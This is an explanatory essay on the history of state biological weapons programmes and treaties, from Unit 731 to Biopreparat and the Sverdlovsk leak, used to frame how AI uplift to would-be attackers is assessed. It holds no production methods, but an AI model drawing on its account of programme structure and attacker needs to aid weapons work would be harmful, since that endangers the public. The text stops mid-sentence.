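# Biological Weapons History, State Stockpiles and Non-State Threats in the Assessment of AI-Enabled Biorisk

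## Biological weapons and the terms of risk assessment

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin that someone holds or uses for hostile purposes, together with any means of delivering it. Governments have run secret programmes to develop such weapons for over a century, and a few groups and individuals have tried to make or use them. International law now forbids the weapons as well as their use. Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and researchers have been asking whether AI systems make a biological attack more likely, and much of their reasoning starts from this history.

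### Organisms, toxins and contagion

*Biological weapons*, a public guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a biological weapon as having two parts, an agent and a delivery mechanism. The targets can be people, livestock or crops. Some past programmes built missiles and bombs, while others worked on devices for killing a single person. The term is so broad that a tally of "biological attacks" can include both a poisoning in one household and an attempt on a city, so anyone studying large attacks has to separate them from the small ones first.

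Bacteria and viruses multiply inside the people or animals they infect. Toxins, such as ricin from castor beans, are poisons that living things make. They do not multiply or spread from person to person. Their effects resemble those of chemical weapons, and the biological and chemical weapons treaties both cover them.

Only some biological agents spread from person to person. The smallpox virus does so readily, while anthrax bacteria can kill the people exposed to them but almost never pass from a patient to anyone else. The number of victims in an anthrax or toxin attack therefore depends on how much agent the attacker has and how many people it reaches. A small release of a contagious organism can in principle grow into an epidemic whose spread the attacker cannot control.

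That loss of control affects the motive for an attack as well as the damage. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, two bioethicists, argue in Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential are too transmissible to be of any use to a state for attack or deterrence. In the same volume, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane agree that a global catastrophe would not serve a state's usual aims, but add that leaders may wrongly believe they can confine an attack to the enemy, and that an agent can escape by accident. A group that wants mass death for its own sake has no such reason for restraint. If Curran and Eyal are right, deliberate use by a state is less likely, but an accident or such a group could still cause a man-made pandemic.

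### The law on use and possession

The law on biological weapons developed in two steps, nearly fifty years apart. At a 1925 conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war, France suggested a protocol against using gas at all, and, according to NTI's history of the treaties, Poland proposed adding bacteriological methods. The resulting Geneva Protocol entered into force in 1928.

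The Protocol prohibits only the use of biological weapons in war, so a government could join it and go on researching, producing and storing them. The disarmament scholar Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads the agreement as a contract, because the parties accepted obligations only "as between themselves". On this reading, a party attacked in violation of the Protocol could lawfully retaliate in kind, and the Protocol did not protect states outside it, colonies or insurgent forces. Several governments stated this reading in formal reservations when they joined, and for decades a government could defend a stockpile as a means of retaliation. Most of those governments have since withdrawn their reservations, and most states and legal scholars now treat the ban on use as customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has joined.

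The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) removed that defence. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, so another state's violation no longer excuses its own. Parties must also destroy any weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and may not help anyone else obtain them. Each government must prevent such work anywhere under its control, including by private laboratories and sects. The central article does not mention use, but the parties affirmed at their Fourth Review Conference that use would in effect violate it.

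Whether a culture of bacteria violates the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the treaty bans agents only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine against it, and an army may study how to protect its troops. If the laboratory keeps far more than the vaccine work needs, the excess is evidence of a violation, though a government can often explain it away. Equipment is rarely conclusive either. The United States once argued for judging equipment by whether its design revealed a forbidden use, but the overview notes that few weapons or devices would meet that test.

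Specialists call such research and equipment dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. Tristan Volpe, writing in Bertherat and colleagues' collection, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military users share it so thoroughly, and their activities look so similar, that states struggle to verify any agreement about it.

The BWC also has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a standing organisation that visits plants and checks declarations. Under the BWC, a party that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council, whose permanent members hold a veto, to investigate. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001.

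A Working Group that the parties set up in 2022 has returned to the question. Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report by the end of the August 2026 session. They still disagreed on whether any verification arrangement could be legally binding and on what a proposed new group on verification should discuss. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even a successful session would lead to more talks, and inspections would not begin soon.

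Guthrie nonetheless gives the BWC a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators feared. This is plausible but very hard to test, because without inspections outsiders cannot say with confidence which governments gave up the weapons, which never wanted them and which hid them.

### Stockpile, programme and latent capability

Accusations against states often conflate stockpiles, programmes and latent capability, which require different evidence. A stockpile consists of agent or filled munitions that a state keeps ready for use. A state programme is an organised government effort to develop biological weapons, even if it never fills a munition. A defence ministry that pays a secret institute to turn a bacterium into a weapon has a programme as soon as work begins. Latent capability means the people, laboratories and plants with which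 a state could start a programme. A country with vaccine factories and trained microbiologists but no order to build weapons has only latent capability.

Inspectors can count munitions if they can find them. A programme leaves behind budgets, orders and people who later talk. Latent capability is easy to see in almost any industrial country, but it is very little evidence of intent. The distinction between programmes and weapons matters even for the best-known totals. A study cited in the NTI collection found 23 states since 1915 with a certain or likely programme, but that figure doesn't show how many of them ever held a usable weapon.

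### The actors

Risk assessments usually sort possible attackers by their resources, into lone individuals, small groups, well-funded groups and states. A lone individual has only their own skills and the equipment they can get. A small group can divide the labour, but more people might reveal the plan. A well-funded group can employ specialists for years. A state can also provide whole institutes, official secrecy and legal cover.

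Yassif and her co-authors favour different approaches to non-state actors and states. Non-state actors, individuals or groups not acting for a government, usually lack trained people and money, so governments can hope to stop them by denying them materials and expertise. States have both, so Yassif and her co-authors prefer to influence their incentives by making a programme costly and its benefits doubtful.

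In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found undefined terms for threat actors, such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced". In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), "moderately capable groups" have hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level skills, which many readers would call a large organisation. Zhang proposes describing each actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. On a single scale, a rich sect without biologists and a skilled biologist without money might both count as "medium", although they would need quite different help.

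Insiders are hard to place on any scale that ranks actors by resources. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) singles them out as actors who can get past the checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider.

### Two kinds of AI system

A language model, such as Claude or GPT, is an AI system that learns from text and then answers questions and carries out tasks. It can explain a scientific paper, help to plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or proposes molecules or sequences. Examples include AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, and Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect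 bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. They know of no published study in which anyone has used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed the result in the laboratory.

Language models and biological design tools are usually thought to help different people, but this division is already blurring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists. Several participants thought that language models could make biological knowledge easier for many users to obtain, while others were more concerned that design tools would expand what sophisticated actors could attempt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools, so less skilled users can direct those tools in ordinary language. Testing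 either kind of system alone may therefore understate what a person could do with both.

### Uplift and threat models

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as the internet. A model's high score on a biology examination does not establish uplift, because the user might have found the same answers in a textbook. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it with the internet and a language model. The uplift is five percentage points. The same result can be described as a success rate 1.5 times as high, which sounds larger. Neither figure applies to experts, who may not need the help, or to a longer project in which the same novices would fail at a later step.

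Chan and colleagues expect states to gain proportionally less than other actors because states start from a high level of capability. A modest gain could still matter more in absolute terms where specialists and advanced laboratories are already in place. Estimates of uplift also become outdated quickly. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models created in 2022.

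A threat model specifies who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and with what help from AI. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, covers "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which an individual or a very small group tries to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. It treats anthrax and misuse by states as requiring separate analysis. This restriction is sensible because changing the actor or agent changes which obstacles matter, and therefore which kinds of AI assistance would count as uplift.

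### Why the assessment depends on history

The place of history in all this is easiest to see in a formula that *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies to catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

In a hypothetical case where terrorists make one serious attempt every five years, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.05 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. An AI system that doubled the success rate would double the expected harm if the frequency of attempts and the deaths per success stayed the same. But attempts might become more frequent, since people may try more often if they think they are more likely to succeed.

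In this example, a successful attack occurs about once a century. If such attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, a fifty-year record will contain none about 61 per cent of the time. If they were twice as frequent, the record would still contain none about 37 per cent of the time. Fifty years without a successful attack is therefore some evidence that the rate is low, but it does little to distinguish one low rate from another.

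Assessors therefore have to reason from old state programmes, failed attempts, and proxies, such as harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The historical record is uncertain, because investigators may struggle to tell an attack from a natural outbreak or an accident, and governments have made false accusations. Experts also draw opposite lessons from it. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) reports that less worried experts cite the practical difficulties of such weapons and the lack of major attacks despite decades of warnings, while more worried experts cite experiments which suggest that the technical barriers are falling.

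The evidence on states comes from archives, defectors, inspections and intelligence assessments. The evidence on groups and individuals comes from case reports. Researchers have also counted programmes and attacks and developed theories of why most efforts fell short. Newer material includes experiments with AI users, reports of suspected misuse of deployed AI systems, and risk models meant to combine all this evidence.

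## State programmes before the 1972 ban

Historians know more about the programmes that ended before the Biological Weapons Convention than about most later ones, because governments have opened many of the budgets, orders, interrogation reports and trial papers. Britain and the United States have released a great deal, but Japan destroyed much of its records and Russia's military archives remain largely closed.

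### German sabotage and the interwar programmes

In the First World War, Germany organised the first state campaign of biological warfare, which targeted animals. Armies still used horses and mules to haul guns and supplies, and the Allies bought many of theirs from neutral countries. From 1915 the German General Staff sent agents to infect these animals before shipment. The agents worked in the United States, Argentina, Romania, Spain and Norway. One of them, the American-born doctor Anton Dilger, ran a small laboratory in a house outside Washington. German authorities rejected at least one proposal to spread disease among people in Britain, and historians know of no human deaths from the sabotage.

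There is no reliable count of the animals the campaign killed. Agents had reason to exaggerate their successes to the superiors who paid them, and horses and mules packed into ships often died of ordinary disease. There is no good evidence that the campaign delayed an Allied operation. It needed few people and no stockpile, and its budget is unknown.

Between the wars, biological weapons work moved from saboteurs to military laboratories. *The Role of Scientific Discovery in the Establishment of the First Biological Weapons Programmes* (Davison, 2005) traces the change from small cultures meant for livestock to organised programmes directed at people, animals and plants. In France, the chemist Auguste Trillat began military research in the early 1920s, largely because French officers expected Germany to go further in the next war. The German invasion of 1940 stopped the work, and France resumed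 it after the war. The Red Army had a programme by the late 1920s, but Stalin's police arrested several of its leading figures in the purges of 1937 and 1938 and shot some of them. Historians of the early Soviet programme rely on scattered documents, foreign intelligence reports and later recollections, so estimates of its size and budget are mostly guesswork.

### Unit 731

Japan is the only state known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war. Its programme grew from the ambition of one army doctor, Ishii Shirō, who ended the war as a lieutenant general. The historian Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, repeats an account that the signing of the Geneva Protocol in 1925 first convinced Ishii that Japan needed such weapons. If the account is true, the ban on their use helped draw attention to them.

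Ishii set up a research laboratory in Tokyo in 1932 with the approval of senior army authorities. The next year about ten doctors, all using false names, began experiments on prisoners in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. In April 1936 the chief of staff of the Kwantung Army, Japan's force in Manchuria, asked the Ministry of War for a permanent unit, and Emperor Hirohito approved the plan soon afterwards. The army called it the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department, but it is better known as Unit 731. The ministry's journal entry on the emperor's approval refers only to units for "epidemic prevention", so it shows that he authorised the unit but not what he knew of its purpose.

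By the end of 1939 Ishii's network had branches in several Chinese cities and a staff of 10,045, of whom 4,898 worked at the core sites in Tokyo and at Pingfan, outside Harbin. Many of the researchers came from Japan's leading universities. A separate organisation, Unit 100, worked on diseases of animals and crops. According to testimony at a later Soviet trial, Unit 731's budget for 1940 was about 10 million yen.

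The network first used its weapons in 1939, against Soviet troops on the Mongolian border. Tsuneishi thinks they caused few casualties, and at least one Japanese soldier died of typhoid after handling the material. In 1940 and 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked Chinese cities. The best-documented attack, on Ningbo on 27 October 1940, started a plague outbreak that killed 106 people. Two local researchers traced every victim by name and published the list in 1994. Tsuneishi considers the Ningbo attack the deadliest of those on cities but a military failure, given the risk to the bombers. Ishii told his superior in February 1941 that spreading disease deliberately "is not as easy as some people think". At Changde, a year after the Ningbo attack, Chinese officials kept the casualties in single figures.

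In 1942 the army used the weapons on a much larger scale during its campaign in Zhejiang province, and Japanese troops then advanced into the contaminated area. A Japanese medic captured by American forces in 1944 told interrogators that more than 10,000 soldiers had fallen ill and more than 1,700 had died, mostly of cholera. He had seen the figures at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed they were too low. According to Tsuneishi, the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after this campaign. Ishii's researchers kept working on munitions and were expanding production again in 1945. Tsuneishi describes production for particular operations, with no large standing stockpile.

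### Counting the dead in China

Estimates of the programme's victims mix two groups, prisoners who died in experiments and people who died in attacks. For prisoners, Tsuneishi counted at least 850 deaths, using an American report and a list of specimens that a Unit 731 pathologist took to Japan in July 1943. The count includes 66 specimens from an epidemic in the city of Changchun and 30 labelled as suicides, but it leaves out field tests and the last two years of the war.

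Most specialists accept a figure of about 3,000 deaths at Pingfan. *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation* (Johnson, 2021) cites testimony that 500 to 600 prisoners died each year, and 600 deaths a year would total 3,000 over five years. The American historian Sheldon Harris estimated 10,000 to 12,000 deaths, according to *Biological warfare in the 1940s* (Gormogons, 2010), a blog post that summarises his work.

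The estimates for the attacks differ far more. Harris estimated that 300,000 to 500,000 civilians died in assaults on more than 70 cities and towns. Daniel Barenblatt, who wrote a popular history of the programme, gives similarly high numbers in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2025), including 210,000 cholera deaths in Yunnan province and 200,000 in Shandong. In a wartime paper that researchers found in 2011, the army doctor Kaneko Junichi put the infections from six attacks at about 26,000. Kaneko worked for the programme, and his figure was a calculation of the weapons' effect.

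Part of the gap arises because cholera and plague were already present in China, and war had brought hunger, mass flight and the collapse of public health services. A historian who attributes a province's whole epidemic to an attack will reach six figures, while one who counts only traced cases, as the Ningbo researchers did, may find a hundred. For Zhejiang in 1942, Tsuneishi writes that all the victims were Japanese soldiers, yet Barenblatt puts the deaths in the province that year at more than 50,000. The medic's figures came from Japanese military statistics and could not have settled how many Chinese civilians died.

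The evidence therefore establishes that Japan used biological weapons repeatedly and killed civilians with them, but it does not support the precise estimate of deaths per attack that a risk model would need. The evidence from Ningbo comes closest, but it covers only one city, and the attack there was among the most successful.

### The immunity deal and the Khabarovsk trial

The Japanese army burned almost all the records of the experiments as the war ended, and Johnson notes that no prisoner is known to have survived to testify. *Cultural context in medical ethics* mentions a few photographs and hundreds of autopsy reports that escaped the fires. Ishii and most of his senior colleagues returned to Japan, where American forces had sole authority over them.

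American investigators began questioning members of Japan's biological weapons programme in September 1945. The investigators' first two reports, of November 1945 and May 1946, described bombs but did not mention experiments on people or attacks on China. Kitano Masaji, one of the programme's leaders, later told Tsuneishi that the chief of Japanese intelligence had ordered him to keep quiet about both. An analyst who read the two reports in the summer of 1946 could reasonably have concluded that Japan had never used its weapons.

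The Soviet Union broke this silence at the end of 1946, when it told the Americans that it wanted to prosecute. When questioned again, Ishii and others confirmed the outline of the Soviet claims, and two further American reports in 1947 described the experiments. The United States now wanted to get the data and keep it from the Soviet Union. China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead* quotes an American document that called the data "of such importance to national security as to far outweigh" the value of prosecution. The scientists received immunity in exchange for their results, and no member of Unit 731 who had returned to Japan stood trial for war crimes.

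Historians disagree about what the United States gained. The last of the four reports praised information that American laboratories could not have obtained "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". Harris judged the data to be of minor significance at best. Johnson replies that much of the work followed the scientific method and met American expectations, though he still finds the deal unjustified. The praise deserves some suspicion, since it came from the side that had just granted immunity in exchange for the data.

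The Soviet Union held its own trial in Khabarovsk from 25 to 30 December 1949. The twelve defendants ranged from the former commander of the Kwantung Army to a private who had been a laboratory orderly. All were convicted and sentenced to between two and 25 years in labour camps, and the survivors were home by 1956. Polunina (2014), in *Soviet War Crimes Policy in the Far East*, used Soviet archives to show how far politicians managed the proceedings. Ministers proposed the range of sentences to Stalin a month before the trial began. Prosecutors relied on a secret 1943 decree against Nazi criminals that did not mention the Japanese, and blurred the difference between Soviet citizens and Russians living in Manchuria, apparently to make the decree fit. Polunina thinks the sentences were light because Soviet officials, too, wanted the prisoners' knowledge.

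The Soviet Union published the testimony in several languages in 1950, but Western governments and newspapers mostly ignored it or called it propaganda. A representative of General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo said that a "full investigation" had found no evidence that Japan had used biological weapons, although American investigators had already confirmed the main claims in secret reports.

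Polunina argues that critics were wrong to treat the evidence as false because the trial was unfair. The transcripts contain far more checkable detail than those of Stalin's show trials in the 1930s, and later sources have confirmed the central facts. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, credit the journalist John Powell with exposing the immunity deal in 1981 and describe how Japanese scholars used wartime diaries and army papers to establish when and where attacks took place. In 2002 a Tokyo court found that the army had experimented on prisoners and waged biological warfare, although it rejected the Chinese plaintiffs' claims for compensation.

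Records of Japan's wartime germ warfare programme are still being released. The US National Archives offers researchers a list of 1,400 selected documents, and in May 2025 Japan's national archives released the staff rosters of Unit 1644, the programme's Nanjing branch. KUOW's *New details emerge about Japan's notorious WWII germ warfare program* reports that the Japanese government nevertheless maintains that it has found no evidence of experiments on Chinese prisoners. *Researching Japanese War Crimes Records* (Drea, Bradsher and colleagues, 2006) says that Soviet and Chinese records were almost unobtainable in the West during the Cold War and that access remained very limited afterwards.

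### Britain and Canada

Britain began its programme in 1940 at Porton Down, the army's chemical warfare station in southern England. Lord Hankey, a minister who feared a German attack, authorised the work, and the bacteriologist Paul Fildes led a team of a few dozen people. The team stockpiled about five million pieces of anthrax-contaminated cattle feed to use against German livestock in retaliation. Britain never used the feed and destroyed it after the war. Trials on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, left the ground so contaminated that the government did not declare it safe until 1990.

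The German programme that Hankey feared hardly existed. Hitler had forbidden offensive work, and the Allied scientists who searched German laboratories in 1945 found only small and disorganised research. British intelligence had taken German interest and ability as signs of a programme.

After the war Britain's military chiefs at first gave biological weapons a high priority, and Porton's scientists held trials at sea between 1948 and 1955. By the late 1950s the government, which had nuclear weapons and was looking for savings, had given up offensive work. Defensive research continued, and in 1962 a Porton scientist, Geoffrey Bacon, died of plague.

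Canada began work on biological weapons early, at the urging of Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, and private donors supplied some of the first money. Its main contribution was a large test range at Suffield in Alberta, which British, American and Canadian scientists shared. Canada's work remained closely tied to that of its allies.

### The American programme

The American programme started later and became much larger. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked scientists in 1941 to assess the danger, and President Franklin Roosevelt approved a programme in 1942, headed by the pharmaceutical executive George Merck. Camp Detrick in Maryland, later Fort Detrick, became its main laboratory in 1943. The programme employed nearly 4,000 people at its wartime peak and cost about $60 million, compared with about $2 billion for the atomic bomb. American planners also considered destroying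 Japan's rice crop. The Army built a production plant in Indiana, and Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States in 1944. The war ended before the plant had filled any bombs, and the government sold the plant to the drug company Pfizer.

American work shrank to research after 1945 and expanded again during the Korean War. A new plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, began production in 1954, and the United States then held a real stockpile. Until 1956 its policy was to use the weapons only in retaliation. After that the president could order their use in a general war, but no president ever did. The programme's known deaths were three workers at Detrick who died of infections between 1951 and 1964. In 1977 the Army told Congress that it had carried out 239 open-air tests, many with organisms it believed harmless and some over American cities.

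In 1952, China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of using biological weapons in Korea. Washington denied it, but its secret bargain with Ishii made the charge easier to believe. In 1998, researchers published what appear to be Soviet Communist Party documents from 1953 that describe the accusation as fabricated. A few historians still dispute these documents, which a journalist had copied by hand, but no American document confirming the attacks has emerged from an extensive archive. Carus (2015) warns in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that several supposed uses of biological weapons never took place or rest on poor evidence.

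British and American files are most useful for questions about money, staff and decisions. They are a weak guide to what the weapons would have done in war, because neither country used them. Officers had to estimate casualties from tests on animals, trials with substitute organisms and experiments on volunteers. The organisations that passed these estimates to politicians needed funding, which is a reason to read the estimates cautiously. Japan did use biological weapons in war, but its army burned most of the evidence.

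### Nixon's renunciation

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, says it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years" by then, so technical failure was evidently not the reason he ended it.

The military case for biological weapons was weak. They acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The speechwriter William Safire remembered Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain by proving that they worked. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, supported ending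 the programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate.

The United States also had diplomatic reasons to give up biological weapons. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on them in July 1969, the United States still had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and many governments were criticising its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. At home, thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and a nerve gas leak on Okinawa in July 1969 caused another scandal. Both accidents involved chemical weapons, but the public and Congress tended to treat chemical and biological weapons as one issue.

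Nixon could answer some of this criticism while giving up little of military value. He renounced biological weapons completely but kept the chemical arsenal, promising only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. This difference suggests that he based the extent of his concessions on military value, while the protests and the British proposal help explain the timing. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins.

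The stockpile was small for such a long programme. The Army held hundreds of kilograms of dried agent, thousands of gallons of liquid agent, many tonnes of fungus for attacking crops, and filled munitions. Much of the country's capability lay in the Pine Bluff plant, which could have produced more. Over the next three years the Army destroyed the stocks site by site and recorded the quantities, while civilian agencies reviewed its safety plans. No international inspectors checked the figures, so foreign governments had to rely on the Army's assurance that the list was complete.

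The list had at least one gap. Since the 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had paid an Army unit at Fort Detrick to develop and store poisons for covert operations. After Nixon's order on toxins, Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom in a laboratory in Washington. Richard Helms, the agency's former director, said he had told his staff to destroy the material, but nobody could produce a written order.

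The CIA found the toxin during an internal search in 1975, and a Senate committee under Frank Church made the case public that September. Gordon testified that he had not thought the president's order applied to the CIA's toxin. William Colby, by then the director, told the senators that the project's surviving records were very incomplete. There was no sign of a White House plan to evade the ban. A mid-level official had kept the toxin for five years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified, was already in force when the Senate learned of the toxin.

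## Secret state programmes after the 1972 ban

When the US Senate learned of the CIA's hidden toxin in 1975, the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, as had South Africa, which began a much smaller programme in 1981. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it. All three governments hid their weapons programmes for years.

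Britain's draft of the treaty might have made secret programmes more difficult. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated left out both provisions.

### The Soviet expansion and its civilian cover

At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The documents are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with former weapons scientists, most of whom remembered the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as the expansion's most influential advocate. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin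 and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov apparently saw military money as the quickest way to catch up. He reportedly complained that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal.

Soviet officials also had doubts about Nixon's renunciation. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons.

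American agencies had encouraged this belief. The FBI and the US Army had been passing false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 a double agent claimed in messages that a secret American programme continued. The National Security Council learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, thinks it had no effect on the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained do not mention the operation, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so this is weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

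A secret Soviet edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which began work in 1973 or 1974. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work and had about 40 research and production sites. The armed forces kept their own laboratories, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran others. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 civilian ones, while Leitenberg puts the whole network at 40 to 50. The totals differ partly because it is hard to decide whether a vaccine plant with a secret wartime role counts as a weapons plant.

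Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from several thousand scientists and technicians to 30,000 or 40,000 people. The higher figures cover the whole network, which also made real medicines, so they are a poor measure of how many people knowingly worked on weapons.

Most employees did not know the full purpose of their work. Officials used cover stories, telling the public that the work was civilian biotechnology and many of the staff that it was defence against an American attack. Only people with a special clearance, stricter than the one for nuclear weapons, could learn the real aim. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the armed forces meant to use the weapons, and Zilinskas found that the scientists he interviewed could offer only educated guesses. A chemist or an engineer could therefore contribute to a weapon through tasks that looked harmless, which is why writers on AI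 misuse sometimes cite Biopreparat.

Much of the programme's strength was in plants kept ready to make agent in wartime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight, which together could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. In peacetime, a visitor might have seen only an ordinary factory with spare capacity.

### The Sverdlovsk deaths

The first public sign of the programme was an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, where dozens of people died of anthrax in April and May 1979. Reports reached Western newspapers early in 1980. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked Moscow for an explanation under the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

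The story that infected meat had caused the outbreak was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, animals south of the city had died of it that spring, and people can catch it from infected meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak presented their case in the United States. They reported 96 patients, 79 of them with the intestinal form of the disease, and 64 deaths. Meselson, the biologist who had advised Nixon's White House, was in the audience. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those present found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

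In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the region's party chief at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he gave no details. The chairman of his disarmament committee then said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

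Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together the cases from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, and from gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies. Russian pathologists had already used the autopsies to show that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which was hard to reconcile with bad meat as the cause.

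The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors and families about where each patient had been in early April 1979. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. When the team mapped these patients by where they probably spent the day, 57 were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip. Many of the patients who worked in the strip lived elsewhere, so a map of home addresses would have shown a much weaker pattern.

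Five men who fell ill neither lived nor normally worked in the strip, but they helped to fix the date because they had attended army reserve classes at a base inside it. A diary confirmed that the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday. For the rest of April, fewer than two per cent of the readings showed wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that Monday, and livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to cause cases along the path of the wind.

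Meselson and colleagues concluded that the bacteria had escaped from the military site during the day on 2 April. They counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The argument is strong because its evidence came from independent sources, such as widows, pathologists, vets and an airport weather station. The map showed where and when the release began, but not what the laboratory had been doing. Officers there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allows.

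The usual explanation of the accident is that workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. It comes from Ken Alibek (Kanatjan Alibekov), a former deputy head of Biopreparat, who described the error to PBS Frontline. He did not work at the site, so his account is second-hand, and Russia has never let Western inspectors in to check it.

### Pasechnik, Alibek and what others confirmed

Sverdlovsk raised suspicions about one laboratory, but Western governments still had no idea how large the programme was. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. Their understanding changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to Wright's obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he described a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. Zilinskas dates his arrival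 to March of that year and Leitenberg to late October, although the two men wrote a history of the programme together.

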